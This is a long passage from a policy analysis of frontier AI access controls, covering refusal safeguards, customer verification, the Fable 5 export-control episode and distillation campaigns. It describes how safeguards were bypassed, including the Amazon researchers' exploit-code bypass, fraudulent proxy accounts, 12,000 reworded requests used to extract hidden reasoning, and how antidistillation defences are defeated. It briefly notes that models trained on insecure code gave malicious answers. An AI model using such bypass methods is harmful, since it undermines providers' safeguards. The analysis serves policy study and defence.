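Anthropic now also charges for some refusals that used to be free. In June, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal cost nothing if it came before the model had produced any output. Anthropic now charges for such refusals in the frontier-development category and two others, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge is a weak deterrent for short requests. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), a 400-token request costs 0.4 cents, and 10,000 of them cost $40. A refusal costs a dollar if an agent sends 100,000 tokens of code and notes with each request. An innocent user with a long project therefore pays far more for one mistaken refusal than someone testing the safeguards with short questions pays for one attempt.

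### Later models and other developers

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to Anthropic's help page, the frontier-development safeguard applies to both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The examples on that page are distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and kernels (the low-level programs that run on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples, although Anthropic doesn't present the list as complete.

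Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 no longer has the section on novel safeguards, where Anthropic described the research restriction in June. Its introduction names safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, so someone who read only this card could have missed the restriction. The details now appear in the help pages and the API documentation, which in late November still listed a refusal category called "frontier_llm" for requests that could help develop competing models. That documentation covers the Fable models and several cheaper Claude models, but Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model, so the category may not apply to all of them.

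It is less clear whether the safeguard applies to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the public and restricted versions differ primarily in those two fields. Anthropic also left the research safeguard out of its June announcement, so its absence from these descriptions doesn't rule it out. The November API documentation doesn't settle the question, because its list of models with classifiers stops at Fable 5.1.

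It is also unclear whether OpenAI or Google has a similar block. Customers would notice a visible block because their requests would be refused, but a hidden one, like Anthropic's first version, could operate for a long time without their noticing. Critics knew about Anthropic's hidden block only because the company had disclosed it. If OpenAI and Google have no such block, a laboratory that Anthropic turns away can now use GPT-6.2 Astra, a much stronger alternative than GPT-5.5 was in June.

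## Checking who the customer is, and export controls on model access

A classifier that reads only the request can't distinguish a careful laboratory from a reckless one, so a provider that wants to treat them differently has to find out who is asking. Customer verification means checking who a customer is, and sometimes who owns it and what it will use the model for, before granting access. Banks have long done this to catch money launderers, and AI companies now do some of it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to two models, but Anthropic had no way to check which users were foreign nationals.

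### What a provider can find out

If a start-up in Singapore wanted to run research agents on a frontier model, the provider would probably first check the identity of the person opening the account. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through the API. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder to open hundreds of accounts. The document shows that a real person opened the account, but it doesn't identify that person's employer.

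The provider can then look up the company in the business register and check that its address, website and bank account match. This catches invented companies, but not a real company that somebody set up recently to buy access for someone else.

A provider also needs to know who owns its customer. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would no longer serve companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't sell, such as China. Applying this rule requires a method for counting indirect ownership. Suppose a Chinese technology company owns 60% of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60% of a start-up in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the start-up, which is below the limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the start-up, so a provider that checks for majority control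 at each layer would refuse to serve it. If the Chinese company instead bought 45% of the start-up directly and supplied all its chips, the start-up would pass under either method.

Nationality is separate from ownership and location. The start-up may employ a Chinese engineer in Singapore and a Singaporean in San Francisco. A network address gives the provider a rough idea of where a request comes from. To learn nationality, the provider would need documents from every employee and a way to tell which of them is typing, though no one is typing when an agent works overnight.

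The provider can also ask what the customer wants the model for. The answer is useful when it fits the customer's known business, as when a hospital wants help securing its own network. AI research is harder to judge, because careful and reckless laboratories can both truthfully say that they train models. To tell them apart, the provider would have to ask who reviews the agents' work, which systems the agents can reach and how the laboratory protects its weights, and then check the answers with an on-site inspection.

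All these answers go out of date. Owners sell their shares, employees leave with their passwords, and a company that started with customer-service chatbots may begin training its own models. The provider has to repeat its checks and compare the customer's declared purpose with usage logs, if it keeps them. A verified customer can also pass its access to others, and some proxy services do this as a business.

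### Programmes for trusted customers

Some AI companies use verification to give a few customers more access than the public gets. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber for people who defend computer systems. By May the programme was part of a three-level scheme, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cites The Decoder. The public level offered a model with standard restrictions, the middle level had looser filters for defensive work, and the top level offered a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

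Anthropic's counterpart is Project Glasswing. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners, who use Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but is no more capable.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from a British defence think tank, accepts that there are good reasons for such access levels but objects that each company invents its own. Some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have received. RUSI asks who sets the levels, by what published criteria, and what an applicant can do after a refusal.

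In cybersecurity, it is fairly clear whom to trust. A bank can prove that it owns the network it wants to defend, and it has a strong reason to defend it. A similar programme for AI research would be more awkward, because many of the laboratories with the most use for research agents compete with the provider. Anthropic would have to judge whether a rival's safeguards were good enough, and it would have a commercial reason to decide that they weren't. Shevlane's suggestion that an independent body set the terms of access therefore makes more sense for AI research than for cybersecurity.

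### A voluntary preview, then a compulsory shutdown

The US government's first move in June was a mild executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on the 2nd and which was published in the Federal Register. It was a scaled-back version of a draft that he rejected hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

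Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government. Because the tests measure only hacking ability, the framework would not cover a model that was excellent at AI research but poor at hacking.

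Trump also specified that this part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The government could still use its powers under other laws, and it did so ten days later.

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters to impose an export licence requirement on a single company without public rulemaking. The bureau had sent Nvidia such letters about products bound for China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the letters had typically covered chips and chipmaking equipment for particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter was unprecedented in covering any foreign national anywhere, including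 those living in the United States.

The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that it could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also said that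 the Commerce Department's AI testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the fix. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but if its account is right, the danger was far too small to justify the shutdown.

The government's best argument doesn't depend on who was right about the bypass. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a view on which a fast, sweeping suspension is the cautious choice, because officials can stop the export first and settle the technical dispute later. This is a good argument for shutting a model down over a weekend, but a weaker one for the 18 days that the controls on Fable 5 lasted.

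### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic switched off both models for Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Even a passport check would have misclassified many people, because US export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign. An Indian engineer with a green card could lawfully have used Fable 5, but an Indian colleague on a work visa could not. Anthropic would have needed proof of both identity and immigration status from users of a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

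Business customers were no easier to check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that the controls could apply wherever they had built the models into their own tools, including sales platforms, code-management systems and autonomous agents. An American company's tool may send a request to Fable 5 on behalf of a contractor in Toronto, but Anthropic sees only the company's account.

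On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He didn't address Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Mythos 5 therefore returned first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because it had few users and Anthropic knew who they were. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, though a bypass of them had started the dispute, and it was open to the public.

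The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to important models, share information about bypasses quickly, provide computing power for government research and work towards a voluntary industry standard. It published these promises on the day the controls ended, but didn't call them conditions.

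None of these promises involved checking customers' nationality. Unless Anthropic has since built such a check, a second letter like the first would force it to cut off everyone's access again.

The shutdown interrupted AI research only slightly, because Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout and laboratories outside the company went back to the agents they had been using a few days before. The government was able to withdraw the model worldwide in an evening, but it took two weeks to restore access for the first few organisations.

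### Asking instead of ordering

OpenAI received a request from the government rather than an order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it previewed three models in its GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI said it had shown the government the models' capabilities beforehand and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. It planned a general release within weeks. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* put the number of partners at about 20.

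How much say the government had over the list is uncertain. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relayed a report from The Information that the administration would approve customers one by one. OpenAI itself mentioned only sharing the names. The company described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but HSF Kramer questions how voluntary any such review can be after what happened to Anthropic. RUSI adds that companies may cooperate because giving the government early access can help them win contracts.

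The request to OpenAI was much easier to carry out than the order to Anthropic, because OpenAI had to identify only about 20 organisations, while Anthropic would have had to identify every foreigner among its users. But such a short list excluded nearly everyone from the GPT-5.6 preview, including careful university groups, regardless of their safeguards.

### Whether a model's reply is an export

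Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Bureau require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The models' hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign spies, but it is hard to see how a rule about military-intelligence users in those countries covers civilians elsewhere, such as a paralegal in Canada.

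Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face and says that, of three things the government might be trying to control, the model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But API customers never receive the weights, so restricting the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including people the company might need to fix the flaw.

Export controls could also apply to a model's answers. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. A research agent's design for an advanced chip might also be covered, because the United States already controls those chips. Code for a training run would be harder to include, because the Trump administration abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have controlled model weights.

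The most doubtful theory is that any use of the model counts as an export. Fable 5 customers never see the model's weights or source code, and the Bureau said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or its source code, is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion about foreigners inside the United States. For them, an export requires a "release" of technology, and the Bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release.

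Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison from the same regulations. Programmers convert the source code they write into object code, which computers run. An expert can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source, yet the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This comparison is persuasive for an ordinary user who asks a few dozen questions, but it would be less so for a customer whom Anthropic had caught collecting millions of answers.

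In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown, which takes the bill as a sign that the Bureau currently lacks the power to control remote use.

The government might instead have used sanctions law, which already restricts some cloud services for Russia. However, the main sanctions statute forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

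No court seems to have resolved any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Bureau's head, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The government can therefore issue a similar order again, and if it lifts that order within three weeks, a court may never rule on it either.

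### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution could stop Congress or an agency from making Anthropic or OpenAI turn customers away. It doesn't stop the companies from doing so by choice, because it restrains only the government. Nine months before the directive, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examined whether the First Amendment would allow the government to require a developer to get approval before releasing a model's weights or opening an API.

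Mark and Scher think that the weights themselves probably have no free-speech protection. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, challenged a licence requirement that restricted its publication. A district court agreed that his software was a form of speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished the source code that people read from the object code that instructs a machine. The case set no binding precedent, but Mark and Scher think that weights are more like object code, since people don't read billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. This comparison supports the government on the speech question but weakens its position in the dispute over what counts as an export.

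A model's answers are more likely to be protected as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text a person produces with a model as that person's own speech. The Supreme Court has also protected the right to receive information, even foreign propaganda. The government may therefore be restricting speech if it bars an American from using a model's API.

That wouldn't make every restriction unlawful. Courts can accept a licensing system for speech if it has clear standards and quick decisions, applicants can challenge a refusal in court, and the government bears the burden of justifying it. They are more lenient towards rules that regulate only how, when or where people speak, regardless of what they say. They are much stricter with a rule that singles out a subject, and require the government to show that it serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than necessary.

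Lutnick's letter would have fared badly if judged as a licensing system. Commerce published no standards for granting a licence, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Mark and Scher doubt that the First Amendment covers speakers outside US jurisdiction, which gives the government a response to First Amendment challenges from many of the people affected, but not from foreigners living in the United States.

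On this reasoning, the legal test for a rule against automated AI research would depend on the rule's design. If Congress told providers to refuse questions about pretraining, the strict test would probably apply, because the rule would single out a subject. A limit on how many agents an unverified customer may run at once would be easier to defend, because it applies whatever the agents write. It would also be less precise, since it would slow a bank rewriting its software as much as an AI laboratory.

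Mark and Scher consider two objections to their view that courts would uphold a well-designed approval system. One is that a language model does almost everything by producing text, so a rule about its dangerous conduct is also a rule about speech. The other is that training a model to pass a mandatory safety test could change its answers on unrelated subjects. Other kinds of training have had this effect. For example, models that researchers trained to write insecure code sometimes gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code.

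They reply that stopping a model from giving instructions for a biological weapon is closer to banning conduct than to censoring opinion. They also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban that prevented a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups. The government didn't have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States, so courts may accept restrictions based on harm that hasn't happened yet.

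The precedent is less helpful for slowing AI research. Terrorist groups are an identified danger, whereas the harm from faster research depends on what the researchers eventually build. Mark and Scher warn that some courts may find the loss of control over AI too abstract, and suggest that biological weapons would make an easier case. The government would probably have more success restricting a research agent on the grounds that it can also design pathogens than on the grounds that it can improve other models.

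They also conclude that an approval system needs a new law from Congress, and worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. Lutnick avoided the delay by sending a private letter, but other developers couldn't tell from it what would get their own models banned. As a compromise, Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau publish the technical thresholds that concern it, in a category that export law reserves for newly controlled items, so developers would at least know them before releasing a model.

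### Proposals and rules since June

Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a fair and transparent process. In October it was reported to have given lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Critics objected that the proposal would let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. This limit would make it hard for the government to restrict a model merely because it speeds up AI research, since that danger is seldom imminent.

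The Bureau has meanwhile imposed a new ownership test for chips. Since 19 November, it has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, as well as companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The Singapore start-up with a Chinese parent two layers up would be covered if it rented enough chips to train a model. The rule doesn't require Anthropic or OpenAI to ask who owns the start-up before selling it access to a research agent.

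## Distillation: training a rival model on the outputs

A customer that gets past a provider's checks can save the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Closing the account later doesn't remove the saved answers or stop the new model, which runs on computers the provider doesn't control.

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over training on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission, which American developers forbid in their terms of service. In 2026, American developers accused Chinese laboratories of doing this through tens of thousands of false accounts.

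### How a student model learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Suppose the text so far is "The run crashed because the", and the stronger model, or teacher, gives "disk" a probability of 60%, "network" 30% and "chip" 10%.

In the classic form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the weaker model, or student, trains to match the whole list. A loss measures the mismatch:

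L = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the student initially gives the three words 30%, 30% and 40%, the loss is about 1.18. It falls to 0.90, its lowest possible value, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the loss over many passages of text.

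API customers usually receive only the text. The student then trains on the single word the teacher wrote, with loss −ln q(w). If the teacher wrote "disk", the student learns to make "disk" more likely, but the text doesn't show that "network" was half as likely and "chip" was unlikely. Averaged over many samples from the teacher, this loss equals the loss on the teacher's full probabilities, so training on text alone still moves the student toward those probabilities, but it takes far more text.

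Some APIs used to return the probabilities too. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that many providers have restricted access to the probabilities because they make copying easier. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert therefore thinks "synthetic data" is a better name than "distillation" for what laboratories do today.

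### Why developers hide the reasoning

The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, and a student model learns almost nothing from that number about how to solve the problem. The reasoning that the original model writes before its answer is much more useful, because it shows how to split the problem up and what to do when a step fails.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, showed how useful distillation can be when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples made with R1, most of which included full reasoning. One of these, built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest. The same Qwen model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead, a method in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training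 makes the successful attempts more likely.

The summaries that most American developers return in place of the full reasoning are weak protection. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) reconstructed approximate reasoning from a teacher model's summaries and answers, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on it. They trained another copy on the teacher's real reasoning. The second copy was better at first, but after both went through reinforcement learning, they performed essentially the same on the harder tests. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

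The reconstruction only has to reach the answer by steps the student can imitate, even if they differ from what the teacher wrote. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the steps that work. These experiments tested only small students, and only on mathematics, so they don't show how much a laboratory would lose by training a very large model on summaries.

### What the student picks up

Distillation works best on skills that are fully visible in the text. A student model can pick up a teacher model's tone and layout from a modest number of examples. It can also learn from worked solutions in mathematics and code. It can learn when to search a file, run a test or call another tool from an agent's transcript, which records each action.

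It is less clear whether distillation alone makes a student reliable. DeepSeek's distilled model easily beat the one trained by reinforcement learning, but Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did better for almost every model they tried when both methods used the same questions. Differences between the teachers may explain some of this disagreement, since DeepSeek's teacher, R1, was far stronger than the 14-billion-parameter model that taught most of Javaheri and colleagues' students. In the smaller models on which they could test the combination, distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone.

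They explain this by counting how often a student solves a problem at least once in many attempts. Distillation raised that figure more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning needs a success to build on, even if the student solves the problem only once in fifty tries.

A student model picks up much less of the broad knowledge that a model gains in pretraining. Lambert estimated that two Chinese laboratories had collected a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens of Claude outputs by February. That is about 8 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens of examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. But Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and even the higher estimate is under 3% of that total.

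Training on a model's outputs also doesn't give the rival the chips and engineers that produced the model. Large-scale reinforcement learning is especially hard to replace with distillation. Lambert points out that most of its computing cost goes into generating attempts, which have to come from the model being trained rather than from another laboratory's model. A laboratory that distils Claude can start this stage with a better model, but it still has to pay for the computing.

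Anthropic adds that its safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that copying a frontier model's general reasoning can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking skills, even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. It gives no figures for this. If the finding is right, a provider can't protect a capability just by blocking questions about it.

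### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the first detailed accusation, on 23 February. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly targeted Claude's coding and tool use. DeepSeek targeted its reasoning, and also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

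Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access from proxy services, also known as transfer stations. These businesses open accounts in bulk under false identities and resell access to them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

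OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, Lawfare reported. The White House added its own complaint on 23 April in a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that Trump was due to visit Beijing the next month.

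Anthropic's September report describes much larger campaigns. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot. DeepSeek generated over 12.1 million in 14 days of July, about 80 times its total in the February account. Anthropic also accused Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime.

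Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's replies, and kept exchanges to train on. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model. They included engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau and someone working with data from a Russian defence agency, whose files went to an American company.

The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

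Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not by mid-2025. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, while Anthropic's report, published the same month as the advisory, describes Moonshot as targeting its Opus models. These inconsistencies don't refute the general accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with the advisory's individual claims.

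*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, gives totals of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. Both numbers come from Anthropic's disclosures in February and June, so they add little independent evidence. They also leave out the much larger September figures.

### About 670 exchanges per account

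February's 16 million exchanges were spread across 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. A research agent can use dozens of exchanges to repair one crashed training run, so an ordinary programmer with a coding agent could reach 670 within days. A provider that looked at each account separately would have little reason to suspect most of them.

Later campaigns varied a lot. The averages below use the figures in Anthropic's two reports and, for Alibaba's spring campaign, those that SCSP took from Anthropic's June disclosure.

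| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | not known |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
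| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |

A daily limit low enough to stop Moonshot's forwarding would also have stopped almost every paying customer. Even Alibaba's busiest accounts may not have looked unusual next to those of a company running several agents around the clock.

A laboratory doesn't need many accounts to get something useful. Anthropic's August risk report counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of agents, according to rud.is (2026), a security blog. If each account made 670 exchanges and every exchange counted as a transcript, 15 accounts would meet the first condition.

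The provider therefore has to find links between accounts. In February Anthropic noticed DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. It traced some of them to particular researchers. It also looks for tens of thousands of prompts that differ only slightly and target the same narrow skill.

This takes time, and the laboratory keeps whatever it collects in the meantime. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. Javaheri and colleagues infer from the public reports that providers mostly recognise such campaigns in hindsight.

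Some ways of collecting a model's outputs leave no pattern to detect. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic believes MiniMax set up its own proxy service behind a shell company to collect conversations in the same way. These prompts come from people with real problems, so a classifier that looks for artificial prompts would presumably not flag them. They may also be better training data than anything a laboratory could invent.

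### How much of China's progress it explains

None of the three laboratories accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. DeepSeek had earlier disputed the claim that it built R1 on American models' outputs, according to Javaheri and colleagues. China's foreign ministry responded to the September advisory within days, calling it unfounded accusations and smears (Stan 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

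In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accused the United States of protecting a monopoly. The point about the technique is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint about access, because anyone can download an open Chinese model without a false name or a stolen card. The spokesperson didn't address the false accounts.

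American officials infer the importance of distillation from its scale, but scale is weak evidence. Lambert thought in February that the outputs could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but he didn't consider them crucial to the Chinese laboratories' abilities, and he called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Training a model on another model's answers sometimes makes it worse, and finding out which answers help is a research problem that the laboratory has to solve for itself.

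The September figures weaken that part of Lambert's argument, because 12 million exchanges in two weeks is not negligible. They also count against Kevin Xu's argument, made in June in his newsletter Interconnected, that independent Chinese laboratories distil because they lack data, while those inside large technology companies have their own and need distillation less. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, of the biggest campaign it has measured. Alibaba evidently thought distilling Claude was worth the effort, even if it may have needed Claude less than Moonshot did.

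Benchmarks don't establish how much China's progress depends on distillation. SCSP used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 tests. The American lead on it shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. If distillation were the core of China's strategy, one might expect another year of it to narrow the gap further, but the gap might have grown more without it. SCSP warns that convergence doesn't establish causation and credits Chinese engineers with real gains.

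A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the Claude outputs, which only the accused laboratories could do at full scale. Until one of them publishes such a test, the most plausible view is that distillation helps a capable laboratory improve particular skills cheaply and saves it some computing power, but would do little for a laboratory that couldn't already train a strong model. This is consistent with Kratsios's memorandum, in which he wrote that the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

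### Defences

Since the spring, Anthropic has added other defences alongside its summaries. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a common way of getting Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning. The laboratories have kept looking for other ways. One tried over 12,000 differently worded requests, found a few that worked and used those in a larger campaign. Closing such gaps is worthwhile, but if Javaheri and colleagues are right, a laboratory can do nearly as well with the summaries as with the full reasoning.

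A provider could also alter its outputs to make them worse training data. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, dates from 2025. It nudges the teacher towards words likely to harm the performance of a student trained on them. On a set of primary-school mathematics problems, it lowered the student's accuracy by about 40%, but it also lowered the teacher's by 20%.

That result assumed a student that trains on whatever it receives. Libon and colleagues found that cleaning up the collected text recovered much of the loss, and that a laboratory that sent twice as many queries could recover nearly all of it at the three mildest settings they tried. Javaheri and colleagues then tested the method with reinforcement learning added. The damage almost disappeared in students whose teacher had lost 10% or 30% of its performance. It lasted only when the teacher had lost 86% and was too poor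 for anyone to pay for.

The three agencies nevertheless recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. Limiting the change to suspects spares most customers, but it could bring back the distrust that Anthropic's hidden research safeguard caused in June. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such measures.

Blocking particular subjects has worked at least once. Zhipu tried to distill Fable 5's hacking skills but gave up because the cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees considered weaker. When one company blocks a subject, a rival can therefore still try to get the same skill from another company's model with weaker safeguards.

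Companies have good reason to share what they know about distillation. Someone whose false account is banned by Anthropic may have another at OpenAI, and proxy services serve many customers at once. One pool of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic gives technical indicators to other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. The White House plans to help companies coordinate and to pass on what the government learns, according to ASIS International. Sharing would be most useful against a customer that spreads its requests over several cloud platforms and resellers.

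Legal action has done little so far. Developers' terms have forbidden training competing models on their outputs for years, but Lambert knew of no action against any of the smaller companies and academics who did it. A developer suing a Chinese laboratory would have to prove who was behind the false accounts and then enforce the judgment in China. The US government could impose sanctions, but China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures if the US uses distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. Lambert also urged caution in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, because hasty rules could restrict a technique that researchers everywhere rely on.

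He thinks the only sure remedy is to stop offering the best models through an API and use them only in the developer's own products. He doubts any leading company will do this soon, because APIs are such a basic part of their business. Even then, people could record the products' outputs.

### Copying a research agent

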